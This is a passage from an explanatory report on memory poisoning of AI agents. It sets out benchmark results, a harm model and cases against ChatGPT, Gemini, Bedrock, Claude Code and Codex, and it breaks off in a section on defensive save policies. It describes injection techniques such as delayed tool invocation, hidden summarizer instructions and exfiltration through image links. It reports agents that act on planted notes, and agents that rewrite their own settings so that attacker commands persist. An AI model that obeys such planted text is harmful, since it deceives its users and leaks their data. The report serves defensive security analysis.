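Hₘ = r₁u₁h + r₂u₂h + … + r<sub>T</sub>u<sub>T</sub>h

Here r is the chance that the store contains the record and the session retrieves it, and u is the chance that the model then acts on it. T is the number of sessions before somebody removes the record or stops using the assistant.

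If r × u stays constant at q, the sum is T × q × h, which exceeds the harm from the first session once T is greater than p₀/q. With a p₀ of 0.4 and a q of 0.05, that takes more than eight later sessions. If q instead starts at 0.05 and loses a tenth of its value each session, the sum levels off and never exceeds (0.05/0.1) × h, or 0.5h, which is only slightly more than the 0.4h from the first session.

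The sum is large when staff often ask about the subject of the record, few honest records compete with it and the model relies on its own notes. Because q is an average over all sessions, the sum is small when most requests concern something else. For example, an assistant that mainly books meeting rooms has very few sessions in which a false record about Acme could affect the reply.

An attack that reaches memory usually does harm through both the immediate reply (H₀) and the corrupted memory (Hₘ), so its total harm is H₀ + Hₘ. The stronger claim, that Hₘ alone is larger than H₀, is the one worth testing.

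### One corrupted observation in MemoryDojo

MemoryDojo, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, measures both sides of this comparison in the same runs. It chains 97 kinds of task from AgentDojo, an earlier benchmark of prompt injection against agents that use tools, into 155 sequences, or trajectories. Each task is a session with a fresh context window, and only the memory and the state of the simulated mailbox, bank account or other environment carry over to the next. To test the chains, the researchers ran every pair of tasks in order to check that the first didn't spoil the second, then replayed each full sequence.

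In 93 of the trajectories, every task comes from one domain (office work, travel, banking or the messaging service Slack). Another 31 mix the four domains, and the remaining 31 repeat those mixed trajectories after the researchers have filled the memory with ordinary conversations.

The attacker has a fixed goal in each domain, such as getting the agent to recommend a particular hotel or transfer $10 to a certain account. The researchers usually add the attacker's text to one tool result in the first session and leave later tasks unchanged, so from then on the text can influence the agent only through memory. They record whether the agent carries out the goal in each session.

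The rate for the first session is reported separately because ordinary tests of prompt injection measure it. Task-level behavioral reach is the share of later sessions in which the agent carried out the attacker's aim. Behavioral reach is the share of runs in which the agent did so in at least one later session.

The single-domain trajectories contain 802 sessions across 93 runs, or about 7.6 sessions per run after the first. With the memory system A-MEM and a simple attack text, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in 21.02% of later sessions. The expected number of later sessions affected per run is therefore about 1.6 (7.6 × 0.2102), compared with 0.25 for the first session. For Mem0, the corresponding numbers are about 0.6 and 0.21.

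The next table shows the same calculation for all five memory systems, using both the simple texts and the texts refined for each system. The agent's model is GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Memory system | Simple text: first session | Simple text: later sessions | Simple text: runs with any later effect | Refined text: first session | Refined text: later sessions | Refined text: runs with any later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
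| A-MEM | 0.25 | 1.60 | 46% | 0.19 | 3.36 | 71% |
| Graphiti | 0.23 | 0.59 | 25% | 0.04 | 0.71 | 30% |
| Letta | 0.24 | 1.17 | 17% | 0.26 | 3.53 | 51% |
| Mem0 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 15% | 0.10 | 1.60 | 40% |
| Memora | 0.23 | 1.55 | 39% | 0.25 | 2.27 | 67% |

The later effect is larger in every row, by a factor of about 2.6 to 17. With the simple texts, this is entirely because there are more later sessions. Yang and colleagues point out that the immediate effect was stronger than the effect in any single later session for all five systems. At these rates, the combined later effect exceeds the immediate effect after two later sessions with A-MEM, Letta or Memora and after three with Graphiti or Mem0. If a user ran only one more task before deleting the memory, the original reply would have done more harm on average.

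The refined texts reversed the per-session comparison. Yang and colleagues selected them for their effect on later tasks, and some lost much of their immediate effect. With Graphiti, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in 23% of first sessions for the simple text and 4% for the refined one, while the rate in later sessions rose slightly. A tester who looked only at the first session would conclude that the refined attack had almost stopped working. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) similarly describes agents that had low attack rates in a single interaction but remained vulnerable when the attack took effect in a later one.

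The averages hide a lot of variation between runs. With Letta and the simple text, five runs in six had no affected later sessions, and the rest averaged about seven each. With A-MEM, nearly half of the runs had affected later sessions, averaging about three and a half each. Run length also matters, because the nine longest runs provide about a quarter of the later sessions, whereas most runs had only four or nine. A typical short run with A-MEM would have about 0.8 affected later sessions, still three times the figure for the first session.

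### Where the later effect fades

Long sequences show whether q holds steady. In the mixed trajectories, which run for up to 60 sessions, Yang and colleagues compared the first ten sessions after the attack with those more than 30 sessions after it. With A-MEM, Graphiti, Mem0 and Memora, the agent carried out the attacker's aim less often in the later group, and retrieval also declined for most of them. With Letta, the rate stayed at about 15%. Part of Letta's memory is always in the context window, so a corrupted note there doesn't have to be retrieved by a search.

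The attack also succeeds less often when the later task is outside the domain the attacker chose. With A-MEM, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in 22% of later sessions in that domain and 4% of those in other domains. With Graphiti, the attack had no effect outside the domain. Much of the drop occurred because the model did not act on content it had retrieved.

Existing memories reduced the effect further. The researchers had each memory system process about 48 ordinary conversations before the attack, and then ran the same mixed tasks. Each of these runs has about 21 later sessions, so the expected numbers are:

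| Memory system | Empty memory: first session | Empty memory: later sessions | After 48 conversations: first session | After 48 conversations: later sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 0.07 | 1.73 | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| Graphiti | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Letta | 0.07 | 2.99 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Mem0 | 0.05 | 1.35 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Memora | 0.17 | 1.77 | 0.20 | 1.11 |

Letta had the largest later effect when its memory started empty, but none when the memory already held honest records. Retrieval of the attacker's content fell from 56% of later sessions to 8%, and the agent didn't act on it in any of them. Yang and colleagues suggest that the earlier memories influenced what Letta moved into the part of memory it always loads. In the other four systems, the record's total effect in later sessions still exceeded the effect of the first session, but this took between two and five later sessions,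 and the totals were roughly 40–60% of those for an empty memory. Dilution by honest records probably explains most of this reduction.

Results were mixed when the attack came halfway through a single-domain run, after some real work was in memory. With the refined text, Letta's later rate fell from 46% to 7% and A-MEM's from 44% to 32%, but Mem0's rose from 21% to 25%. An agent in use for a year would have far more than 48 conversations behind it, so the rates from empty stores are probably too high for a mature assistant. They better fit a new assistant or one that has just started on a new subject.

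### Memory that loads in every session

Some assistants skip the search and load a whole memory file each time, which fixes r at 1 for any record in the file. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this design in *After the Attacker Leaves* with a benchmark of 101 attacks in 12 everyday settings such as banking, email and travel booking. They used Nanobot, a small open-source assistant that puts its memory file in the system prompt at every turn, with an instruction to apply saved preferences without asking for confirmation. For the attacks through memory, they ran five new sessions after the one in which the agent read the attacker's text.

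The effect of attacks through memory did not wear off over the five sessions. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, immediate attacks worked in 22.9% of cases. In attacks through memory, the agent acted on the saved text in 16.7–22.2% of cases in each later session, for a total of 0.94 harmful actions per attempt, compared with 0.23 for immediate attacks. GPT-5.4 had the smallest gap of the five models, at 0.42 compared with 0.23. As in MemoryDojo, attacks through memory did less harm in a single later session than immediate attacks did, but more in total over the five sessions.

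The rates stayed steady partly because of the method. Xu and colleagues sent the same follow-up request, on the subject of the planted text, in all five sessions and set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, so each session nearly repeated the last. They describe the rates for later sessions as an upper bound, because most requests in a real week would be unrelated to any one record. When they moved the memory attacks to Hermes-Agent, the share that worked at least once fell from 22.2% to 5.6% for Claude and from 52.8% to 27.8% for Qwen3, the most vulnerable model.

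With scheduled tasks, a corrupted memory can take effect without a related request. Nanobot wakes every 30 minutes by default, reads a list of standing tasks that the agent has written for itself, and carries them out with no user present. If an attacker gets an entry onto that list, T grows by 48 a day. The five models saved such an entry in between 3% and 93% of attempts, and then carried it out at most wake-ups. GPT-5.4 saved the entry in only one of 30 attempts, but then acted on it in four of the five later rounds. By the next morning, an assistant with such an entry might have sent several dozen copies of a private file to a stranger.

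### How one record becomes several

A corrupted record can also produce new ones. Suppose an employee asks where to pay Acme, the search returns the false account, and the assistant includes it in its answer. The application saves this exchange like any other and creates a second record from the assistant's answer, perhaps "Acme's April invoice goes to the new account". The next time someone asks, two records support the attacker's account.

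In a store with one user, a false record multiplies slowly. If the assistant acts on it in 20% of sessions and the application saves the result 90% of the time, ten sessions add about two copies. The copies do harm mainly by helping the claim stay among the top k results, and they also make it harder to remove.

Yang and colleagues traced this process by comparing the memory before and after the first session. They call any record that held the attacker's content after that session an original. Records that gained it later, including older uncorrupted notes that the system rewrote, are descendants. The table divides the later sessions that retrieved the attacker's content by which kind of record they retrieved.

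| Memory system | Simple text: originals only | Simple text: descendants only | Simple text: both | Refined text: originals only | Refined text: descendants only | Refined text: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 60% | 8% | 32% | 37% | 13% | 50% |
| Graphiti | 82% | 5% | 13% | 63% | 18% | 20% |
| Letta | 77% | 2% | 21% | 46% | 1% | 53% |
| Mem0 | 78% | 1% | 21% | 54% | 4% | 42% |
| Memora | 62% | 7% | 31% | 48% | 12% | 40% |

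On average, descendants appeared in about 28% of these sessions with the simple texts and 50% with the refined ones. In every session where one appeared, deleting only the original would have left the attacker's content in the context window, assuming the descendant already existed. MemoryDojo doesn't pass retrieved memories to the memory writer, so a new record has to come from something the agent did or said in its session, or from rewriting inside the memory system. An application that saved whole context windows would probably create descendants faster.

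Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent may treat several matching records as an established requirement. That is plausible, and the memory systems with the most descendant records did tend to show more later effects. But those effects can also increase the number of records, because an agent that acts on a record produces new text for the application to save. Their benchmark doesn't test these two explanations separately.

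Copying matters most for memories that expire. In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied two memory designs, one of which keeps only the most recent text and drops the oldest as new text arrives. Ordinary injected instructions disappeared from this memory after a while. The researchers' version led the agent to copy the injected content back into its memory during later tasks, before the old copy expired, and the content was still there after more than 20 rounds.

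The other design was a vector store with 3,000 entries. The agent encountered the malicious page in 300 tasks before testing began, which left about 240 copies of the planted text in the store, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. The copies made up less than a tenth of the store, but when the application retrieved 50 records, about 23 were malicious, even though the user's requests were unrelated. The agent followed the instruction in roughly 77% of test tasks if the store kept the raw text of past sessions, and in 15% or less if the agent condensed its sessions into lessons before saving them.

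The vector store test is weak evidence about the effect of a single forged email. Torres and colleagues object that it relies on the agent saving the same content hundreds of times, which even simple deduplication would prevent. A check for exact duplicates would miss reworded copies, but an agent is still unlikely to visit a malicious page 300 times. The renewal in the first design is better evidence because it followed only three exposures. Yang, He and colleagues tested both designs on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7 Flash, which are smaller and older than the current leading models.

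### The same loop without an attacker

An agent's own mistakes can be enough to cause this cycle. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents that save each finished task and retrieve similar ones as examples. One answers questions about hospital records by writing code, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on networks of connected devices. Each ran mainly on GPT-4o-mini and handled between 1,200 and about 2,400 tasks.

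Xiong and colleagues found that the more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. They call this experience-following. It makes such a memory useful, but it applies equally to wrong answers. If the stored answer is wrong, the agent tends to repeat the error in its new answer, which the application saves and a later task may copy.

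To see the effect on performance, they started each agent with the same small set of examples and varied what it saved afterwards.

| What the agent saved | Hospital questions answered correctly | Driving plans within the error limit | Network attacks identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.89% | 40.53% | 60.25% |
| Every task | 13.04% | 32.48% | 60.00% |
| Tasks that a language model judged good | 31.35% | 37.03% | 60.67% |
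| Tasks whose answers were correct | 38.86% | 50.94% | 63.33% |

The hospital and driving agents did worse when they saved everything than when they saved nothing, even though saving everything gave them over 2,000 examples instead of 100 or 180. The hospital agent was 13% accurate, so most of its new records were wrong. The network agent's performance hardly changed, so the damage evidently depends on the task. The last row is a best case, because the researchers compared each output with the known right answer, which an office assistant doesn't have.

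Another test on the driving agent comes closer to isolating the effect of the errors. The researchers kept the retrieved examples the same but replaced the agent's stored plans with the correct ones. The agent did better immediately. When it saved everything, the uncorrected version fell further behind the corrected one over the run, as one would expect if errors build on earlier errors. Xiong and colleagues also added noise to the driving agent's starting examples, and its performance fell quickly within 500 tasks, even though it saved nothing new.

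Each of these mistakes usually does less harm than a forged bank account, since nobody chose it to benefit a thief, but they are much more common. If the office assistant misreads Acme's terms as 13 days, the company may pay early for months, and each early payment becomes another example of how to pay Acme. Errors in procedures can spread too. Lin and colleagues describe work in which an agent learned new skills partly from its old ones, so a harmful skill influenced later ones.

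### Stores that several people or agents share

If a whole office uses one store, T counts everyone's sessions, and a record from one person's session may harm someone they have never met. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often one user's harmless notes spoil another user's results. In their example, a user asks a hospital assistant how many patients there were "last year" and explains that she means the past 12 months. The assistant saves the exchange. When a colleague asks the same question but means the calendar year, the assistant uses her definition without saying so and answers 2 instead of the correct 0.

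Researchers wrote notes by hand for two GPT-4o agents, one that answers questions about two hospital databases and one that works in Slack. Each note recorded a convention that was reasonable for the user who introduced it. They paired each note with up to three related tasks from other users, all of which the agent had done correctly without the note. With the note in the shared memory store, the outcome changed in 59.6% and 70.7% of runs on the two hospital databases and 57.4% on Slack.

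Yang, Li and colleagues chose conventions that could cause errors and paired them with tasks where they might matter, so their high rates don't mean that most shared assistants give wrong answers most of the time. The rates are better read as how often an assistant uses a note that applies to one person when it is retrieved for another. The type of convention also mattered. Rules about how to calculate or present something changed the outcome in about two thirds of the hospital runs but only 20% of the Slack runs, probably because a chat message rarely depends on rounding.

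An employee checking invoices might ask the office assistant to leave credit notes out of Acme's balance. If the assistant saves that request as a general rule, a manager who later asks what the company owes Acme would get a figure that is too high. The employee did nothing wrong, and the saved record would be accurate if it included who made the request.

Agents can also share a memory store. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that corrupted content can spread through shared memory faster than checks on each agent can contain it, because every agent trusts the common store. It proposes that a write to a shared store should never widen the group the information applies to. The purchasing assistant's note about Acme might reach an accounting agent whose designers saw no reason to protect it against forged messages because it never reads email.

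Developers also build shared memory deliberately, because one user's experience can save another user time. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) presents a system that shares reusable experience between users and keeps personal preferences separate. Its ethics statement calls for consent and for safeguards against unintended sharing in real use. The separation helps with the credit-note problem only if the system recognises that the instruction was one employee's preference. It doesn't help with the forged account, which looks like something the whole company should know.

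### Late effects that nobody notices

When the assistant first reports the new account, anybody who wants to check it can still look at the forged email. When somebody pays the next invoice, perhaps three weeks later, the email is not part of the session, and the person sees only the assistant's answer, in its usual format, to an ordinary question. Lin and colleagues note that a check on a single exchange can't cover both the planting and the effect. The memory writer's rewording hides the connection further, which *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) calls "memory laundering". The delay also adds to the harm directly, because T keeps growing until somebody connects the effect to the planting.

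*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* reports that, in tests of 20 models, planted facts that contradicted what a model had learned in training tended not to last. The paper contrasts these facts with planted preferences and personas. A false capital city would therefore be a poor choice for an attacker. A model does not learn Acme's bank account number in training, so its training gives it no basis for rejecting the forged one.

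The quality of the assistant's other work gives little warning either. *Sell Me This Stock* replayed 23-turn investment conversations on eight models, once with accurate market data and once with manipulated data. With the manipulated data, a standard measure of recommendation quality stayed almost the same, but the agents recommended investments that didn't match the client's attitude to risk in 65–99% of turns. The measure scored relevance, and a risky share can be as relevant as a safe one. The study covered single long conversations, not memory across sessions, but a company that judges its assistant by whether it answers questions fully and politely would miss the same kind of problem.

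MemoryDojo gives mixed evidence on this point. In the runs with a long prior history, poisoning barely affected how many ordinary tasks the agent completed, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything. The refined texts were more disruptive in the single-domain runs, where agents using Letta completed 54% of their tasks with them, compared with 69% with the simple texts. Somebody would probably notice a drop of that size. After the long histories, poisoning also made agents using A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0 worse at recalling the ordinary conversations already in memory. The formula doesn't count this harm, because h covers only the attacker's aim.

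### When one reply is worse

The comparison so far has assumed the same harm, h, in every session. That suits a benchmark in which the attacker takes $10 each time, but in practice the first action may do much more harm than any repeat. With A-MEM and the simple text, the expected number of later sessions affected was about 6.3 times the figure for the first session. The first session therefore does more harm than the later ones combined only if its action is more than about 6.3 times as harmful as the average later one. With Graphiti, the threshold is about 2.6.

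An irreversible payment can easily exceed these thresholds. Suppose the forged email includes a convincing invoice for $80,000, and the assistant is authorized to pay it. A record of the false account might later redirect a few stationery orders worth $300 each. At A-MEM's rates, the expected loss is about $20,000 from the first session and $480 from the later ones. Deleting the only copy of a folder is similar because it can happen only once.

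A leak also does most of its harm the first time. If the assistant sends a stranger the company's customer list, sending the same list next week does little further harm. The Nanobot attacks are different because each repeat can send new information. One reply can also affect many people, for example if the assistant sends every supplier the wrong address for invoices.

Repetition gives people more chances to notice, too. If each harmful session has a probability d of leading somebody to discover and remove the record, the expected number of harmful sessions is at most 1/d. If d is one in five, that is at most five sessions, however long the assistant stays in use. For payments to suppliers, d is fairly high because the supplier eventually asks for its money. If Acme sends a reminder a month after the missed payment, the false record will probably have redirected one or two monthly payments.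 For a false record that makes the assistant recommend a certain supplier, d is much lower because people rarely complain about a recommendation.

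## Cases in products people use

Companies have already tried to plant records that bias an assistant's recommendations, and people rarely complain about biased recommendations. Microsoft (2026) found 31 companies whose web links contained instructions for AI assistants to remember those companies as trusted sources. Most other evidence about commercial products comes from security researchers, who attacked test accounts or test systems and usually reported the results to the vendor.

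| Reported | Product | Form of the memory | Who planted the text | What wrote the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May and September 2024 | ChatGPT | A list of short notes in the system prompt | A researcher | The model |
| February 2025 | Gemini | A list of saved notes that the user can view | A researcher | The model |
| October 2025 | A test agent on Amazon Bedrock | Session summaries in the system prompt | Researchers | The model that summarizes sessions |
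| February 2026 | Several assistants, including Copilot and ChatGPT | Saved facts, stored differently in each product | 31 companies | The model, if the attempt worked |
| By April 2026 | Claude Code | Text files, partly loaded into the system prompt | Researchers | An installation script |
| August 2026 | None (a simulation) | A file searched by keyword | A researcher | A short program |
| October 2026 | Codex | An instruction file in a folder | An unknown attacker | The attacker |

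ChatGPT, the Bedrock agent and Claude Code loaded saved text into every new session, so a planted note reached the model whatever the user asked. None of the people who reported these cases describes a vector search. The cases are therefore evidence of how false text gets saved and what a model does with it, but not of whether a similarity search would have found it.

### ChatGPT's saved memories

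ChatGPT's memory feature lets the model save short notes with a tool, and when the feature was introduced, the application listed these notes at the end of the system prompt in later conversations. In May 2024, soon after OpenAI introduced the feature, security researcher Johann Rehberger tested whether a stranger's text could make the model use the tool. He described the results in *ChatGPT*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red.

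Rehberger tried three routes. A Google Drive document worked, and ChatGPT saved every item in it as a separate memory, which it recalled in a new chat. An uploaded image also worked. When ChatGPT read a web page, it at first saved nothing, and he got it to save memories that way only a few times. He concluded that OpenAI had quietly added some protection against hostile web pages but not against documents or images. He could also plant dozens of false memories at once or delete all the existing ones.

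ChatGPT displayed a "Memory updated" notice when it saved something, so an attentive user could have found and deleted the new entries. OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a model safety issue, not a security vulnerability. He disagreed because an outsider could change the user's profile and so affect every future conversation.

In June 2024 Rehberger reported a more serious version, which he later published as *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. It combined the false memories with an older flaw that let ChatGPT send data to an outside server when it displayed an image. OpenAI had partly fixed that flaw in the web version in December 2023, but the macOS app, released in 2024, still had it. After the user opened a hostile page, instructions saved in memory made the app send the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to his server, in that conversation and all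 later ones.

In September 2024, OpenAI fixed the macOS app to close the route by which data leaked, but Rehberger reported that a website or document could still write to memory. The fix would not have hindered a forger who wanted to plant a false bank account for Acme, because he would not have needed the leak.

The step that saves memories remained vulnerable for a long time. In Radware's later *ZombieAgent* demonstration, a shared file caused ChatGPT to save instructions to its memory, and ChatGPT then carried out the attacker's task before answering each question. In the sleeper memory research, the live product also saved most of the false records in 2026. Rehberger describes no victims, and his demonstrations show that the attack was possible, but not how often it would have worked on other people.

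### Gemini's saved information

Google had taken more care over memory writes. Gemini generally doesn't use sensitive tools while it is processing untrusted content, and this protection seemed to cover the memory tool. In *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, Rehberger bypassed it with a document that instructed Gemini to delay the save until the user sent an ordinary reply. MPBench later included the same kind of attack.

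Rehberger uploaded the document and asked for a summary. After he replied to a routine question, Gemini saved the false details that he was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat. The entries appeared on his saved information page, and when he asked Gemini his age, it answered 102.

Rehberger reported the technique's use against memory in December 2024, more than a year after he had reported the underlying technique to Google. Google rated the risk as low in both likelihood and impact but left open the possibility of a fix. Rehberger promised to add any fix to his post, and the post lists none.

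Google's rating is defensible for a single user. The user has to open a hostile document and keep talking, and Gemini displays a notice with a link when it saves something. Rehberger replies that getting somebody to continue a conversation is probably easy, and that the effect on the user could still be significant. Neither Google nor Rehberger offers a measurement. The IT news site Techzine reports that Google had dealt with an earlier attack much as OpenAI did. Google restricted how Gemini displayed links, which stopped the known data leak, but took no further steps against the injection itself.

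### A travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock is a service companies use to build agents. In October 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a travel assistant on it that could book trips and read websites. The assistant used Amazon's Nova Premier model and default prompts, and had a separate memory for each user.

When a session ends, a Bedrock agent with memory enabled uses a model to summarize it. The summary becomes part of the system instructions in that user's later sessions, and a developer can keep it for up to a year. In Unit 42's scenario, a fictional victim gave the assistant a link to a page with hidden instructions for the summarizer. The chat looked normal because the hidden text was unrelated to the user's question and the model left it out of its reply. But the summary included it, under a heading the model had made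 up.

Several days later in the scenario, the user came back to book another trip. The agent made the booking correctly but also sent the details to a server that stood in for the attacker's. No reply in either session would have alerted the user. To detect the attack, a reviewer would have had to read the summary or the record of the agent's web requests.

Unit 42 showed the findings to Amazon before publishing them. Amazon welcomed the work but considered the problem easy to prevent with features it already offered, especially Bedrock Guardrails, a filter with a setting for prompt attacks. Unit 42, which had left Guardrails off, agreed that its attack did not exploit a vulnerability in the Bedrock platform and that the built-in protections can stop it.

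Amazon also offers a default pre-processing prompt that has a model check whether the user's input is safe. It is less clear how much this check would help, because the user's input in the experiment was only a link. The experiment is weak evidence of how a well-configured agent would behave, but a company that turned on memory without the filter would have the setup that failed.

### Companies that want assistants to remember them

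Most of the evidence that people attempt memory poisoning in practice comes from Microsoft's security researchers. Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens an assistant with a request already filled in. On some sites, the request also contained an instruction to remember the company as a trusted or preferred source. Microsoft calls this AI Recommendation Poisoning and compares it to the tricks websites use to rise in search results.

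Over 60 days, the researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were legitimate businesses, in more than a dozen industries including finance, health and legal services, and one was a security vendor. Some prompts contained whole passages of advertising for the assistant to save, as well as a request for trust. Microsoft traced the practice to ready-made website code whose sellers promise a presence in AI memory.

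A developer can mark the forged Acme email as outside text, but these instructions enter the conversation as the user's own message after the user clicks a button. The assistant has good reason to do what its user asks. A memory system that recorded who stated each fact would attribute these facts to the user, who probably never read the request.

The 50 prompts are good evidence of attempts, but Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the instruction or whether any later recommendation changed. It followed a link for an invented website and found the site in an assistant's saved memories, so the method worked at least once. It says success varied between assistants and over time. Several behaviors that people had reported earlier in its own Copilot could no longer be reproduced. Microsoft credits protections that include filtering prompts and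 separating user instructions from outside content, although that separation seems unlikely to help when the instruction arrives as the user's message.

The number of attempts could be much higher than 50, because the researchers counted distinct prompts and one prompt may appear in thousands of emails. A review of email would also miss most of the buttons, which are on web pages. The harm is hypothetical. Microsoft describes two invented cases, one in which a finance chief spends millions on the wrong cloud provider after clicking such a button, and one in which a business fails after bad investment advice.

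### MemoryTrap in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps notes about a user's projects in text files on the user's computer. In 2026, researchers at Cisco found that it loaded the first 200 lines of these files into the system prompt. They called their attack on the files MemoryTrap.

The attack began with a software project the user had downloaded. Claude offered to install the packages the project needed, the user agreed, and a script in one of the packages ran during installation. The script overwrote the memory files of every project on the computer and changed Claude Code's general settings, so the effect continued in other projects and after a restart. The script also switched memory loading back on if the user had turned it off.

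Cisco's researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every response with a fixed phrase, and Claude followed it each time. They then planted false security rules and asked where to keep an API key, a secret code that gives a program access to an online service. Claude recommended writing the key into the project's shared source code, where anyone who could read the project could see it, and gave no warning.

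Anthropic removed user memories from Claude Code's system prompt in version 2.1.50. The model can still read false notes, but they no longer have the same authority as the developer's instructions. Anthropic also told Cisco that it treats the computer's user and any script running with the user's permissions as fully trusted, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install.

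Anthropic has a point, because an attacker who can run a script on somebody's computer can do damage without a false memory, for example by stealing the API key. Cisco's main concern is that the memory files give the attacker influence that lasts after the user has deleted the bad project. A script wrote the file in MemoryTrap, so the attack doesn't test whether a model can be persuaded to write a false record. It is closer to the attacks that assume write access to the store.

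Idan Habler, one of the Cisco researchers, warned in an April 2026 Help Net Security interview, *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, that one poisoned memory could spread to other users and to the helper agents that an agent starts. Cisco demonstrated spread between projects and sessions on one computer. Spread to other people is still a prediction for Claude Code, although research on shared stores suggests it can happen where people use a common memory.

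### What OWASP calls the weakness

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes Memory & Context Poisoning (ASI06) in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The entry covers corrupted text that an agent keeps and continues to trust. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* presents MemoryTrap as a clear example. Its author helps lead the ASI06 entry and worked on the Cisco research, so this is not an independent assessment.

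The 2025 edition of OWASP's separate list for language model applications has an entry on Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, which covers stores searched by similarity. Claude Code's memory files have no embeddings, so only the agent entry fits them. A false Acme record in a vector database could fall under either entry. A company that checked its assistant only against the vector entry might overlook a memory kept in text files or a list of notes.

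Microsoft's researchers used another catalog, MITRE ATLAS, which describes known attacks on AI systems and lists poisoning an agent's memory as a separate technique.

### Forcepoint's simulation

In August 2026, several news outlets reported on an assistant that could be tricked into recommending a fake travel company. The scenario comes from *Beyond Prompt Injection*, by Syed Hassan Faizan of the security company Forcepoint. An assistant reads a web page about travel disruption, and hidden text on the page names ABC Travel Support as the official provider for emergency bookings. The assistant saves this as a fact and, a month later, recommends the company to a user whose flight has been canceled.

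The demonstration is a short Python program that uses no language model or commercial product. It looks for certain phrases in a web page, saves what follows them in a file, and returns the saved text when it finds words such as "travel" or "urgent". The program always repeats the false advice because Faizan wrote it to do so. A second version scores the saved text for risk and sends the user to the company's official travel service instead. Faizan calls the example a concept, not a full attack. No vendor was involved, and the program could not have harmed anyone.

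Readers of news reports can easily miss this distinction. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes the travel scenario and adds that memory poisoning has already worked against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Other people demonstrated those attacks, and Faizan's program tested none of these products. The program illustrates the order of events well, but the studies that ran real models are much better evidence that an assistant would behave this way.

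### A planted file on a customer's computer

The case closest to a criminal attack came in October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), the company Forever Security found a malicious instruction file on a customer's computer. It was disguised as ordinary engineering guidelines and aimed at Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Coding agents look for such files in their working folder and follow them as the developer's instructions. The file was meant to make Codex install a malicious package, but Forever's software stopped it.

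The researchers then tested the file, mostly with a harmless program in place of the malicious one. Codex ran the program in more than 90% of attempts. It also changed its own settings so that every later Codex session on the computer would run the attacker's command, whichever project was open. Claude Code was harder to manipulate. The researchers wrote a different file for it, and in about half of their attempts Claude Code saved a settings change that sent its requests, along with the user's login token, to a server they controlled.

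The customer seems to have suffered no meaningful damage, and nobody knows how the file reached the Downloads folder. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the researchers see no bug for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch, because the agents are designed to follow these files.

This was a real attempt, but it wasn't memory poisoning in the usual sense, because no model wrote the file as a note and what persisted afterwards was a changed setting. It shows that somebody outside research is trying to exploit the text files that agents trust, some of which also hold an agent's memory. An attacker who knows how to place an instruction file might well try a memory file next.

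### Whether attackers are using it

David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT services company Conscia, thinks attackers do not yet use memory poisoning broadly (O'Flaherty, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, IT Pro, 3 November 2026).

The cases above support him if "attackers" means criminals. The one apparently criminal attempt, to install a package, failed. Researchers carried out all the demonstrations against ChatGPT, Gemini, Bedrock and Claude Code, and none of the accounts names a person or company that lost money or data because of a corrupted memory. Most of the people publishing these accounts work for companies that sell security products, so they would have good reason to publicize any victim they found.

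His view applies less well to businesses that want free advertising. In 60 days, Microsoft found 31 companies trying to influence what assistants remember, using code that a website owner can install like any other plugin. It's reasonable to call this early commercial use, though nobody knows how often these attempts work.

The lack of known victims is also weaker evidence than it would be for an attack that leaves obvious damage. Microsoft could count the prompts because they were visible in links, but a false fact in an invoice or a shared document has no such marker. If the office did pay the wrong account for Acme, an investigator would probably find the forged email, record the loss as ordinary invoice fraud, and have no reason to check the assistant's memory.

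## Preventing corrupted records from being written or acted on

An investigator may never check the assistant's memory, so the company is better off catching the forged account number before anyone sends money to it. The company can block the number when the assistant decides what to save, when the application stores the record, when a search returns the record, or when the assistant is about to act on it. Any of these controls can also block legitimate records, such as a real notice that Acme has changed banks.

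### Narrower save policies

The simplest control is to leave less to the model's judgment. Dash and colleagues recommend policies that define precisely what an agent may store, citing OpenClaw's lower write rates as support. Torres and colleagues ran a cleaner test by changing only the policy. They added three policies of increasing strictness to office assistants that had saved about 98% of attacks to memory without them, and focused on false records worded as descriptions, which were the hardest to detect.

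The first policy is hardly a security check, because a model decides only whether the information will be useful later. About 97% of attacks got through with GPT-5.4 mini and about 80% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, blocked more attacks but also blocked genuine records.

Under the second policy, a model scores four properties of each candidate record between 0 and 1, and ordinary program code combines the scores:

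usefulness = 0.6 × future utility + 0.4 × reliability

risk = type × (1 − origin)

The type score is 1 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a fact. The origin score is 1 for something the user said, 0.5 for a client's email and 0.2 for an untrusted email. The application saves the record if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its risk is below 0.6.

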